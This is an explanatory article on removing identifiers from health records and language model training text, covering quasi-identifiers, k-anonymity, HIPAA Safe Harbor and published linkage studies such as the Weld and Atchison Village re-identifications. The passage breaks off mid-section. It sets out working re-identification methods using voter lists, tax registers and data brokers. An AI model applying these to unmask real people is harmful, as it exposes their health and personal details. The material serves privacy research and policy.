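# Removing Listed Identifiers from Language Model Training Text, and What Linkage Can Still Recover

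## Identifiers, quasi-identifiers and linkage

De-identification removes the details that tie personal data to a particular person, so that others can use the rest. Hospitals de-identify patient records before sharing them with researchers. Many builders of language models, the systems behind chatbots, do something similar to web text before training on it. Both usually work from a list of identifiers. The rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, list eighteen kinds, and the lists for web text tend to be shorter. Most details in an ordinary description of someone's life, such as a job, a birth year, an illness or a house fire, are on neither list. Since the 1990s, researchers have been testing whether someone can use such details to recover a name, first with hospital tables and later with free text.

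A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, an email address or a social security number. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share, such as birth year or occupation, but that can single someone out in combination with others. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) add nationality, employer, acquaintances, places visited and number of criminal convictions, and they regard the possible types as unbounded. The same detail can fall into either class depending on the setting. A date of birth is normally a quasi-identifier, but Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* that it can identify someone directly in a small enough group.

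A linkage attack matches the details left in a de-identified record or text against auxiliary data, which is another source that contains names, such as a voter list, tax register, news story or public profile. If the attacker attaches the correct name, the result is a re-identification.

The best-known case is the linkage of Massachusetts Governor William Weld to his medical records. In the 1990s the state's Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, gave researchers records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, and sold a copy to industry. The commission believed the data were anonymous, but the records still included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002) describes in *k-anonymity* how she paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. The list had the same three fields, along with names and addresses.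 Six people on it shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code.

That makes Weld unique among registered voters, but a resident who never registered could also have matched. Whether we can infer that he was the only matching resident depends on how complete the voter list is. NIST, the US standards agency, allows for this kind of error in its 2023 guidance on de-identifying government datasets, which distinguishes putative re-identifications from correct ones. Still, Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. Pilán and colleagues, citing later work by Golle, give a range of 63 to 87%.

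### Naming a person and learning about one

Attribute inference differs from re-identification. The attacker guesses a removed or unstated fact about a person from the remaining text, and may never find out who the person is. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a de-identified collection of court cases in which every case involving people of a certain nationality ended in the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a neighbour of that nationality is in the collection can infer his verdict without knowing which case is his. For attacks that use language models, *AgentDoxx* (2026) also distinguishes attribute inference from "end-to-end re-identification", which ends with a specific real-world identity.

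Even small words in free text can reveal personal attributes. "Her husband", for example, indicates a person's sex and that she is married. Oh and colleagues measured how much personal information a language model could still infer after the obvious spans were masked. They applied four anonymisation methods to 144 European court judgments and 531 synthetic online texts, then had the model infer fifteen kinds of personal information about every person mentioned. Their protection rate is one minus the share of the original facts that the model could still infer. In the worst results, the rate was 33%, even with over 90% of the listed spans masked.

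That figure needs some care. It is the bottom of a range, and the rate makes no deduction for facts the model would have guessed without any text (half of all guesses about sex are right by luck). Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, do make the deduction. If π is the probability that the model gives to the true answer before it sees the text, and *p* the probability afterwards, their score is

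(*p* − π) / (1 − π),

with negative values set to zero. So a text scores only for what it adds. But this score has a hole of its own, which they exposed with a trick. In de-identified clinical vignettes they replaced the remaining sex cues with their opposites, "he" with "she" and "wife" with "husband". The model's average probability for the true sex was then 0.252, which the score reads as good privacy. When they told the model about the swap, the average rose to 0.769 on the same texts. One attacker's wrong guess is poor evidence that a fact has left the text.

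### The radiologist who keeps bees

A few details that seem harmless on their own can together identify a person. Suppose a woman writes a forum post about a bad week at work. The post contains no names, email addresses or phone numbers, so software that searches for them would leave it unchanged. But she mentions her birth year, her job as a radiologist, her beekeeping hobby and her state, which has 6,000,000 people.

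| Detail | Share of people | Expected matches so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the state | all | 6,000,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 3,000,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 80 | 37,500 |
| Radiologist | 1 in 10,000 | 3.75 |
| Keeps bees | 1 in 500 | 0.0075 |

The formula is the population times the product of the shares:

expected matches = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ

The count can be below one even though the woman exists, because it is the number of matches expected in a state of this size before anyone knows she is there. Once she is known to be there, it is also very nearly the expected number of *other* people who fit, so the chance that she shares her description with anybody is under 1%. Her job narrows the description most, since 75 people would fit without it.

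Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, for instance that radiologists are as common among women born in that year as in the whole state, but they won't be. The exact calculation uses conditional shares. The third factor becomes the share of radiologists among women of that birth year, and the fourth becomes the share of beekeepers among those radiologists. Correlation can raise or lower the count. If beekeeping is popular in the profession and 1 in 50 of those radiologists keeps bees, the count rises tenfold to 0.075. If only a quarter of the state's radiologists are women, the original count halves. If her birth year makes her 22, no radiologist fits and something in the post is untrue.

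Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, apply the same formula to real forum posts and chatbot conversations. In one example, the writer of a post mentions being on the autism spectrum and having social anxiety. A model that treated the two as unrelated used a 10% rate of social anxiety instead of the 50% rate among autistic people, so its estimate of the number of matching people was five times too small. In their method, a language model orders the details, identifies which depend on which, and estimates each conditional share separately. With o3-mini, the method's estimate was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure 73% of the time, against 59% when the same model reasoned step by step without that structure. For one post, the step-by-step version estimated 2,500,000 matching people when the correct number was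 one.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) built a version of the method that needs less computation. They say in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* that its independence assumption often makes the count too low, which overstates the risk. They accept this because a tool that warns users too often does less harm than one that wrongly reassures them, but it is a problem for anyone trying to measure the size of the risk.

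To get from a low count to a name, an attacker also needs auxiliary data that covers the same details. Zheng and colleagues stress that a count of one does not let just anyone on the internet identify the writer, since public databases are unlikely to record most of what people mention in posts. A colleague of the radiologist already knows these details. A stranger would have to assemble them, perhaps from a register of licensed doctors and the website of a county beekeepers' club. If the radiologist never joined the club, the stranger may be unable to narrow the list below a few hundred names.

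### k-anonymity, in tables and in prose

Sweeney addressed the Weld problem by making every match ambiguous. A table is *k*-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values occurs in at least *k* rows. In the following invented table, the first three columns are the quasi-identifiers and *k* is 2.

| Born | Sex | Occupation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | F | Doctor | Asthma |
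| 1970–1979 | F | Doctor | Diabetes |
| 1980–1989 | M | Teacher | Hypertension |
| 1980–1989 | M | Teacher | Hypertension |

Someone who knows that a certain female doctor born in 1974 is in the table cannot tell which of the first two rows is hers. If the publisher had written "Radiologist" in one of them, that row would be unique and *k* would drop to 1. Coarser values provide this protection but leave researchers with less detail.

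The two teachers' rows are as hard to tell apart as the two doctors', but both teachers have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows that one of them is in the table can therefore learn his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. This is attribute inference without re-identification. Sweeney's own sample table contains such a pair. Later refinements of k-anonymity, such as l-diversity, also require the sensitive column to vary within each group.

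*k* counts rows in the released table, whereas the radiologist arithmetic counts people in the state. The second kind of guarantee is called k-map. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* defines it as requiring every combination in the release to occur at least *k* times in some larger dataset, which could be everybody living in the United States. The two counts can differ, since the only female doctor in a small table may be one of thousands in the country. Sweeney knew of k-map and chose the stricter condition, k-anonymity, because a publisher can check its own table but rarely has the outside data needed to count matches in the population.

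Sweeney explicitly assumes in her definition that the data holder can tell which columns also appear in outside sources. That is reasonable for a hospital table with a dozen fields, though she admits that the holder can get it wrong. A forum post has no columns, and one post may mention beekeeping while the next mentions a twin brother or a lawsuit over a fence. If every conceivable detail had its own column, almost every post would have a unique combination of values, and reaching even *k* = 2 would mean deleting most of what people wrote.

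Researchers have tried to adapt k-anonymity to text. *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) names two adaptations, k-safety and k-confusability. Pilán and colleagues object that such methods typically treat a document as a bag of terms and ignore how context changes what a term reveals. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022) trains a model to predict whom a text is about, then masks words until that model can no longer single the person out from *k* candidates. No one has to specify the quasi-identifiers in advance. However, the guarantee applies only to that model and the information available to it, so an attacker with other auxiliary data might still identify the person.

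### When the text trains a model

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, much of it from the web, from which a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Most of the improvement comes from patterns that hold across many pages, such as grammar and widely repeated facts. But no general pattern predicts the digits of one person's phone number, or the hobby of one particular radiologist. The error on such details falls only if the model retains something of the passage itself, and repeated copies of a passage give it more chances to do so. A model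 that can reproduce specific content from its training text has memorised it. How often this happens to personal details has to be measured, and the rates differ widely between models and kinds of detail.

Memorisation matters only when the attacker cannot read the training text. An attacker who has the text, because the corpus is public or a copy has leaked, can read the radiologist's post in full, search for others in the same style and compare the details with auxiliary data. An attacker who can only query the model can learn from the post only if the model retained the identifying details together and some prompt brings them out. Even then, he has to work out whether the radiologist in the output is a real person from the training text or a fictional one.

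## The HIPAA Safe Harbor rule: what it removes and what it leaves

Sweeney's linkage of Governor Weld's records helped shape the rules that American hospitals follow when they de-identify data. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then wrote the regulations known as the Privacy Rule. The Privacy Rule limits what a hospital may do with information that identifies a patient. Those limits no longer apply once the hospital has de-identified the information.

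A hospital can de-identify health information in two ways under 45 CFR 164.514. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert finds and documents that the risk of identification is very small. Safe Harbor is the usual choice, mainly because its instructions look clear, according to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022).

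### The eighteen categories

The hospital must remove the following details about the patient, and also about the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| | Category | | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names | J | Account numbers |
| B | Places smaller than a state, except some three-digit ZIP codes | K | Certificate and licence numbers |
| C | Dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89 | L | Vehicle identifiers and serial numbers, including licence plates |
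| D | Telephone numbers | M | Device identifiers and serial numbers |
| E | Fax numbers | N | Web addresses (URLs) |
| F | Email addresses | O | IP addresses |
| G | Social security numbers | P | Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints |
| H | Medical record numbers | Q | Full-face photographs and comparable images |
| I | Health plan beneficiary numbers | R | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

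Safe Harbor also requires removing parts of the listed identifiers. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from HHS's Office for Civil Rights, gives a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as examples.

Categories B and C let the hospital keep a less precise version of the detail. It may keep the first three digits of a five-digit ZIP code if the area covered by all codes that share those digits has more than 20,000 people, according to current census data. Otherwise it must change them to 000. OCR listed seventeen areas that were too small in the 2000 census, and Krzyzanowski and Manson count thirteen now. Most areas are far above the limit, and the average population was 397,372 in 2020.

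For dates directly related to a patient, such as birth, admission, discharge, death or a laboratory test, only the year may stay. Ages up to 89 may also stay, but all older ages go into a single category of 90 or above, and the hospital must change any year that would reveal such an age. In OCR's example, a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, so the birth year becomes "on or before 1920".

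Anything outside the eighteen categories may normally stay. The law firm Bricker Graydon's guide, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, reproduces HHS commentary that allows ages under 90, sex, ethnicity and other unlisted demographic details to remain. The state, birth year, diagnoses, treatments, test results and most occupations may also stay. So can the treating doctor's name, because category A covers only patients and the people connected with them.

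The list protects well against the attack on Weld's records because it coarsens two of the three fields that Sweeney matched. OCR cites an estimate that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of Americans, compared with more than half for full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. That would still be 120,000 people in a population of 300 million. Coarsening these fields makes it much harder to single people out in a hospital table with only a few columns, but a doctor's note can contain much more information.

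### One note, line by line

Suppose the beekeeping radiologist lives in Wisconsin, which has about 6 million people, and goes to the hospital with a severe allergic reaction. Every detail in her note is invented for this example.

| Original note | After the list | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh, female, born 9 March 1979, record no. 4471902 | [NAME], female, born 1979, record no. [NUMBER] | A, C, H |
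| 18 Orchard Lane, Green Bay, Wisconsin 54321 | Wisconsin 543 | B |
| Admitted 14 June 2024 with anaphylaxis after two bee stings | Admitted 2024 with anaphylaxis after two bee stings | C |
| Blood pressure 82/48 on arrival | Blood pressure 82/48 on arrival | none |
| Radiologist at St Anne's Hospital, works nights | Radiologist at [EMPLOYER], works nights | A |
| Keeps eleven hives, inherited from her father, Peter Marsh, who died of a sting on 2 August 2011 | Keeps eleven hives, inherited from her father, [NAME], who died of a sting in 2011 | A, C |
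| Husband Daniel drove her in, phone 920-555-0142 | Husband [NAME] drove her in, phone [NUMBER] | A, D |
| Seen by Dr Alan Reyes | Seen by Dr Alan Reyes | none |

All five details from the earlier calculation survive: her state, sex, birth year, job and hobby. The expected number of matching people in the state is therefore still 0.0075. The ZIP digits reduce it further. An area of average size, with about 400,000 people, holds a fifteenth of Wisconsin's population. If radiologists were spread evenly across the state, the 3.75 women of her age in that job would become 0.25, and an attacker could single her out without knowing about the bees. (Radiologists cluster around hospitals, so the true figure for a city would be higher.)

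The other remaining lines could help an attacker find auxiliary data. A local newspaper may well have reported a beekeeper's death from a sting in 2011, giving his surname and perhaps mentioning his daughter. An attacker could probably use Dr Reyes's name to find the hospital where he works, and so the part of the state where his patients live, which removing "Green Bay" was supposed to hide.

Many notes are much less revealing than this one. If her note had recorded only her sex, birth year, ZIP area and a case of pneumonia, about 2,500 women in the area would have matched the first three details, and an attacker would have had little information to single her out. Safe Harbor's list does not distinguish between these two kinds of note, so the rule relies on category R and the actual knowledge condition to do so.

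### Unique characteristics and actual knowledge

Category R covers anything unique and identifying that the other seventeen categories miss. OCR's examples include a clinical trial record number, a barcode that is different for each patient, and a code from which someone could work out the original identifier. As an exception, a code that the hospital assigns so that it can re-identify the patient later may stay if it is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose the re-identification method.

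Category R covers characteristics as well as numbers and codes. OCR defines a characteristic as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification, and gives the example of a patient whose occupation is "current President of State University", a job only one person holds. "Radiologist" and "keeps bees" do not qualify, because many people fit each description. Only the combination is unique, and category R does not list combinations.

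Under the actual knowledge condition, a hospital cannot use Safe Harbor if it knows that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) gives the example of a patient whose occupation is listed as former president of the state university. There may be several former presidents, but almost any further detail, such as age, would reveal which one is the patient, so the hospital has to remove the occupation. The hospital also has actual knowledge if a patient gives birth to an unusually large number of babies at once and it knows the press has reported the birth. Who receives the data can matter too. Safe Harbor fails if the hospital knows that the researcher is a patient's relative and would recognise the case, or if someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or algorithm for identifying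 patients.

The rule is less clear when a hospital does not read the notes it strips. OCR defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, which a hospital has when it concludes that the information could identify someone. In several examples, OCR writes that the hospital "must have concluded" this, which sounds closer to a test of what a sensible hospital would have noticed. But in each example the hospital already knows the identifying fact. If software strips a hundred thousand notes overnight and nobody reads them, it is hard to say who at the hospital knows about the radiologist's father.

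A hospital may know of studies in which researchers re-identified health records and still use Safe Harbor, because OCR does not expect it to presume that every recipient has the same abilities. There is a good argument for this, since if reading Sweeney's paper counted as actual knowledge, only hospitals unaware of such research could use the method. The drawback is that the condition does not become stricter as attacks get easier. In 2012, OCR could treat an identifying algorithm as something that one particular recipient might have, and it did not discuss what a hospital should do about a tool that every recipient has.

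### Free text

The same rules apply to a doctor's notes as to a database table. OCR explains that a hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it occurs, if it is recognisable as an identifier. This condition matters because notes rarely label their contents, so "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. In one of OCR's scenarios, a new patient's intake notes contain the words "Newark, NJ" without explanation. They could refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident, so the hospital may leave them in, even though Newark is smaller than a state. In the other scenario, a note mentions that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, and the hospital must remove this.

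Whether a hospital must remove anything else from a note depends on its actual knowledge. OCR acknowledges that a narrative about a patient's history or lifestyle may give context "that readily allows for patient identification", but adds no requirement for such narratives. A hospital complies if it removes every recognisable identifier and has not concluded that the remaining text could identify someone.

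This is difficult to reconcile with OCR's statement in the same guidance that both methods leave some risk of identification even when a hospital applies them properly. OCR writes that although the risk "is very small, it is not zero". That is reasonable for the table with three coarse columns but much less convincing for the radiologist's note, which could still include her job, her hobby and her father's death after the listed identifiers are removed.

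### Expert Determination

An expert can directly assess the risk that a patient could be identified. The expert must know the accepted statistical methods for making information non-identifiable, and must find that there is a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The hospital must have a record of the methods and results, which OCR can ask to see.

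Nobody has defined "very small" as a number. OCR argues that no single figure would work, because the same table can be safe with one recipient and risky with another. It mentions *k*-anonymity as one possible technique but sets no value for *k*. It does not require the expert to hold a particular degree or certificate, although it would review the expert's training and experience in an investigation.

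The guidance describes how an expert might reason about linkage. A birth date is riskier than a blood pressure reading because it never changes and appears in many public records. A blood pressure reading may be unique within a hospital, but it changes from hour to hour and no public register lists it. An expert might also consider the same data riskier in North Carolina, where the voter list was free when OCR wrote the guidance, than in Wisconsin, where it cost over $15,000. If the risk is too high, the expert can recommend deleting values, making them coarser or changing them slightly, or can use a contract to limit who receives the data. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because new sources keep appearing.

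In the radiologist's note, an expert might replace "radiologist" with "health worker" and delete the sentence about her father. In return, the expert might let the hospital keep the month of admission, which Safe Harbor forbids but a researcher studying seasonal allergies would want. *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data* (Moffatt and Leshin, 2024) describes a similar tradeoff for tables, in which a hospital keeps exact ages up to 92 and merges neighbouring ZIP areas to compensate.

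Krzyzanowski and Manson report that few people use Expert Determination, partly because the rule does not specify the documentation required and partly because so much responsibility falls on the expert. Two competent experts could also reach different conclusions about the same data. A hospital with a million notes cannot expect an expert to read each one, so the expert would presumably have to approve a general procedure and test it on a sample.

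### Where the list and the 20,000 threshold came from

HHS published its proposed Privacy Rule in November 1999, received more than 52,000 comments and issued the final version in December 2000, according to the Federal Register (2002). The proposal listed nineteen identifiers to remove, and the smallest geographic area it allowed in a record was a state. Many commenters on de-identification thought this went too far. Some wanted hospitals to remove only direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and to keep ZIP codes and birth dates. Researchers warned that they could not study local patterns of disease without some geography. A few commenters argued instead that no record about a person could ever be truly de-identified, because voter and driver's licence lists were on sale.

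HHS rejected both positions in the preamble to the final rule (Federal Register, 2000). It judged that records without direct identifiers would often remain identifiable, and cited Sweeney's research as evidence that birth dates and ZIP codes carried a significant risk of identification. It agreed that the risk could never be zero, but read the statute as requiring a reasonable balance between risk and usefulness. The final rule therefore let hospitals keep the birth year and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code.

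A fixed list can also remove more than it needs to. HHS took the limit on ages from Census Bureau recommendations, reasoning that very old people are rare enough to stand out. But Moffatt and Leshin found that the number of Americans aged 90 or older rose from 1.02 million in the 1990 census to 1.87 million in 2010. They argue that hospitals could therefore report exact ages up to about 92 without more risk than HHS originally accepted.

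Krzyzanowski and Manson trace the origin of the 20,000-person threshold through HHS's own explanation. The Census Bureau released individual records only for areas of at least 100,000 people. HHS wanted to allow smaller areas and relied on two simulation studies of how many records are unique in populations of different sizes. In *Two Notes on Relating the Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, Greenberg and Voshell (1990) of the Census Bureau found that, with six demographic variables in the data, enlarging the area beyond about 20,000 people gave little further protection. In Horm's study of a population of 25,000, 25% of the records were unique with nine variables, falling to 10% when occupation was left out.

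HHS chose 20,000 because it expected that, after a hospital had removed the listed identifiers, "the number of demographic variables retained in the databases will be relatively small". That assumption is sensible for a billing table but not for clinical notes, where nothing limits the number of personal details. The radiologist's note contains her sex, birth year, area, working hours, marriage, hobby and father's cause of death. It also includes her occupation, which made a large difference in Horm's simulation and which Safe Harbor normally leaves in place.

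These simulations measured uniqueness, only one of the conditions for linkage. HHS expected the real risk to be much lower, since an attacker would find few public tables with matching variables. Most ZIP areas also have many times the minimum population. But the threshold did not estimate the risk of releasing prose.

### Whom the rule binds

The Privacy Rule applies to covered entities: health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and health care providers that carry out certain transactions electronically. It also applies to their business associates, outside companies that handle patient information on their behalf. The rule therefore covers a hospital that trains a language model on its own patients' notes, and a contractor that does the training for it.

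The Privacy Rule normally does not cover a company that collects public web pages to train a model, even when the pages describe illnesses, because coverage depends on who holds the information as well as what it is about. If the radiologist writes about her allergic reaction on a beekeeping forum, neither she nor the forum is a covered entity, and the rule does not require the company to remove anything from her post. The same facts in her hospital file are protected health information. Other privacy laws may apply to the post, but they do not require the company to follow Safe Harbor.

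Once a hospital properly de-identifies a note, the note is no longer protected health information, and the hospital can share it with anyone without a contract. Some commenters in 2000 asked HHS to ban recipients from linking such data with other sources. HHS replied in the Federal Register that its methods already took linkage into account and that it had no authority over recipients who were not covered entities. If a hospital re-identifies its own data, the data become protected again, but the rule usually doesn't apply to an outsider who re-identifies them.

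The regulations also contain a stricter arrangement, the limited data set. It lets a hospital share records that keep full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes, but only for research, public health or health care operations. In exchange, the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients, according to the eCFR text, and the records remain protected health information. Safe Harbor requires no such agreement, so a hospital that posts a de-identified note on the open web has no legal control over the people who copy it into a training corpus.

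## Linkage tests on tables that meet Safe Harbor

Researchers have tested whether tables that meet Safe Harbor can still be linked to names, and their results range from about 0.01% to 25% of people. The results differ mostly because the researchers matched different details and counted different groups of people. The dispute over how to interpret such figures began with Governor Weld's hospital record, although that case predates the rule.

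### How certain was the Weld match?

Sweeney had a rough reason to expect a match before she bought the Cambridge voter list. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she recalls multiplying 365 birthdays by two sexes and 78 years of life, which gives 56,940 combinations. An average five-digit ZIP code has only about 25,000 people. If all the combinations were equally common, about 64% of residents would have a unique one.

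*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) objects that the voter list was too incomplete to prove the match. The list had 54,805 names, but Cambridge had about 99,000 residents. Some of the people missing from the list were children, but roughly 31,000 of the city's 88,000 adults were missing too. Barth-Jones uses the phrase "the myth of the perfect population register" for the belief that an attacker has a complete list.

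He also estimated how much doubt this leaves. If *n* men of Weld's age lived in the ZIP code and birthdays are spread evenly over the year, then

chance that no other man shares Weld's birthday = (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there, which gives a 62% chance that the match was right. With 150 men, the chance is 66%. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list alone gave at best a two-thirds chance of a correct match.

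But this calculation includes men whom Sweeney had already ruled out. The list showed that no other registered man in the ZIP code shared Weld's birthday, so only an unregistered man could have shared it. If 35% of the 174 were unregistered, as in the city's adult population, there were about 61 of them, and the chance that none shared his birthday was about 85%. The list was therefore better evidence than Barth-Jones allows, though he is right that an attacker would have to track down the unregistered men to be certain.

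Weld could have been found without the voter list. He collapsed in public in May 1996 while receiving an honorary degree, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, which tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have looked for a record with those dates and procedures. Weld was an unusually easy target, as Barth-Jones argues, but newspapers also report accidents involving many ordinary people, and Sweeney later used such reports to find them.

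Under Safe Harbor, the hospital record would have shown only Weld's birth year and the ZIP digits 021, an area with 1.25 million people. Barth-Jones counted 7,299 other men of the same age there and found that no combination of birth year and sex belonged to only one person.

### Matching on demographics alone

The 0.04% estimate that OCR cites for Safe Harbor comes from Sweeney's work with census data. Its basis is not entirely clear, because Sweeney's *Patient Identifiability in Pharmaceutical Marketing Data* attaches the figure to birth year, sex and five-digit ZIP code, then applies it to Safe Harbor, which allows only three digits. If the figure describes five-digit areas, the figure for the much larger three-digit areas should be lower.

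Benitez and Malin, in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated the share of each state's residents who could be identified from a table that gives state, birth year, sex and race. Using the 2000 census, they found that between 0.01% and 0.25% of residents, depending on the state, had a unique combination of those fields. This is an upper limit for those fields, because it assumes that the attacker has a complete list of residents with names. When Benitez and Malin instead used the voter lists that states actually release, the rate fell in many states, and in some it fell to zero because the list lacked the necessary fields. The lists cost between $0 and $17,000 per person identified.

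Hospitals may share more detailed files, called limited data sets, under an agreement. When the same calculation included the full birth date and county, as these files can, between 10% and 60% of a state's residents were unique. So coarsening birth dates and places removes nearly all of the risk from demographic matching.

These are estimates of uniqueness, and nobody attached a name to a record. Kwok and Lafky tried to, in a study for HHS that Barth-Jones summarises. Their team compared about 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system with a commercial marketing file. That file had 30,000 records, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. The team found 20 suspected matches. The hospital checked them against its own records and confirmed two, which is 0.013% of the patients.

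The 18 wrong matches matter as much as the low rate, because a real attacker, without the hospital's help, would have had 20 names and no way to know which two were right. Wrong matches are common when the table and the outside source cover different people. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* gives an example in which an insurer covers one in five residents of three states, and an attacker links its claims to one state's motor vehicle records. If three people in the claims data share a set of details, on average only one of them lives in that state, where about five residents fit the same description. The chance that a particular claims record belongs to a particular driver is then 1 in 15, even though only three people in the claims data share those details.

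### What the published attacks had in common

Re-identification has a reputation for being easy, despite such low figures. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) looked for every published attack in which someone had actually re-identified people, and found 14. The average success rate was 26% across all the attacks (95% confidence interval 5 to 48%) and 34% for those on health data (0 to 74%), so both averages are very uncertain.

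Twelve of the 14 attacks were on data that did not meet any recognised standard. In one of them, an expert witness identified 18 of 20 people in a cancer registry that still had five-digit ZIP codes and dates of diagnosis. Only one attack, the Kwok and Lafky test, was on health data that met Safe Harbor. The 34% figure is therefore very weak evidence about Safe Harbor. El Emam and colleagues did not conclude that the rule works, because they had only one test of it. They also warned that unpublished attacks could move the average in either direction, because people may not report failures that seem uninteresting or successes that could embarrass the data's owner.

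Sweeney was the expert witness in the cancer registry case, and she reports that the court sealed her method. She also says that more than 20 academic publications turned down her work on Weld and related analyses. Her main complaint about the review is that it relied on a test that repeated the Weld attack on data designed to resist it. This seems fair, because Kwok and Lafky showed that coarser demographics defeat demographic matching, but not what an attacker could do with the diagnoses, procedures and other details in a hospital record.

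### Housing details in Northern California

In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested a table with many such details. The data came from 2006, when environmental researchers collected air and dust from 50 homes in California and interviewed one adult in each. Thirty-two were in Atchison Village and eight in Liberty Village, both in Richmond, and ten were in rural Bolinas. HIPAA did not cover the survey, but the researchers wanted to know whether a Safe Harbor version would be safe to publish.

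The researchers split into two teams. The scorers, who had run the original survey, kept the participants' names and addresses. The attackers, Sweeney and Yoo, received only the de-identified records and sent back their guesses, and the scorers reported how many were right. The attackers settled on their published method after two preliminary rounds with the scorers.

The table gave no location, so the attackers first had to sort the records by community. They used the survey's publications, which summarised the participants in each place and reported outdoor levels of the pollutant fluoranthene. Exactly 33 records fell within the published range for Richmond, and ten others matched Bolinas. They separated the two Richmond communities by home ownership, because Liberty Village is a rental complex while Atchison Village residents own shares in a cooperative. They identified all 32 Atchison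 Village records correctly.

Next they matched survey records to houses using the county's 2006 property tax register, which they bought for $35. The register listed the owners, rooms, bathrooms and floor area of all 450 homes in Atchison Village, and the survey table had similar fields. Matching on these fields narrowed the choice only a little for most records, because the homes date from 1942 and 40% of them have the same layout. Two records matched only one house each, and three matched 223 houses each.

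Finally, the attackers used a data broker's website to find the names of 1,290 adults who had lived at those addresses, usually with a birth year and the year they moved in. They used a program and census lists to guess each person's sex from the first name and ethnicity from the surname. They then looked for residents who fitted both the house and the personal details in a survey record.

In the first version of the table, the scorers grouped birth years into ranges of ten or twenty years, which is stricter than Safe Harbor requires. The program matched two records to one person each, and one match was right (3% of the 32 participants). When the scorers supplied exact birth years, which Safe Harbor allows, the program found 11 such matches, and eight were right (25%). For 15 of the 32 participants, the attackers had a list of fewer than five names that included the right one.

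The same method failed in the other two communities, even with exact birth years. Liberty Village had no tax records for individual homes, so the attackers estimated the number of bedrooms by measuring rooflines on aerial photographs. The homes were nearly identical, and most had changed occupants during the year. In Bolinas, 90% of the houses had a unique combination of rooms and floor area, but the attackers had to use housing data from years after the survey.

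The lists of residents differed just as much. The Atchison Village list included all 32 participants, the Liberty Village list three of eight, and the Bolinas list five of ten. This supports Barth-Jones's argument that a linkage attack depends on a good register, and also shows that a good one can be cheap.

The 25% rate may not apply to Safe Harbor tables in general. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 42%, and the rate falls to 16% if we count all 50 participants. More importantly, the attackers knew that the participants came from three communities with about 3,000 adults in total. Safe Harbor keeps such small places out of the table, but the survey's publications had named them. In a ZIP area of average size, the same birth year, sex and number of bathrooms would match far more people.

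Sweeney and colleagues reply that this kind of leak is common, since a small rural hospital that publishes a table also reveals roughly where its patients live. They used only 18 of the table's 256 survey fields and simple matching software, so a better-equipped attacker might have done better. However, hospital records rarely include the number of bathrooms in a patient's home. Sweeney and colleagues suggest that prescription records or marketing lists of people with a particular disease could replace the tax register, but they did not test this.

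### Patients in the news

A newspaper report of an accident often gives the victim's name, age, home town, injuries and hospital. Sweeney used such reports to search a file of 648,384 hospital stays that Washington State sold for $50. Of the 81 people in the reports, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record. About a third of those records included sensitive information, such as venereal disease or drug dependency, although most of the patients had been in vehicle accidents. A reporter tried to phone 14 of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed that the record was theirs.

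Washington's file gave much more detail than Safe Harbor allows, including five-digit ZIP codes, ages in months and the month of discharge. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the experiment in Maine and Vermont, then reduced the files to what they took to be the Safe Harbor standard. They had 105,808 hospital stays from 2010 and the names of 244 people from news stories for Maine, and 268,984 emergency visits from 2011 and 47 names for Vermont.

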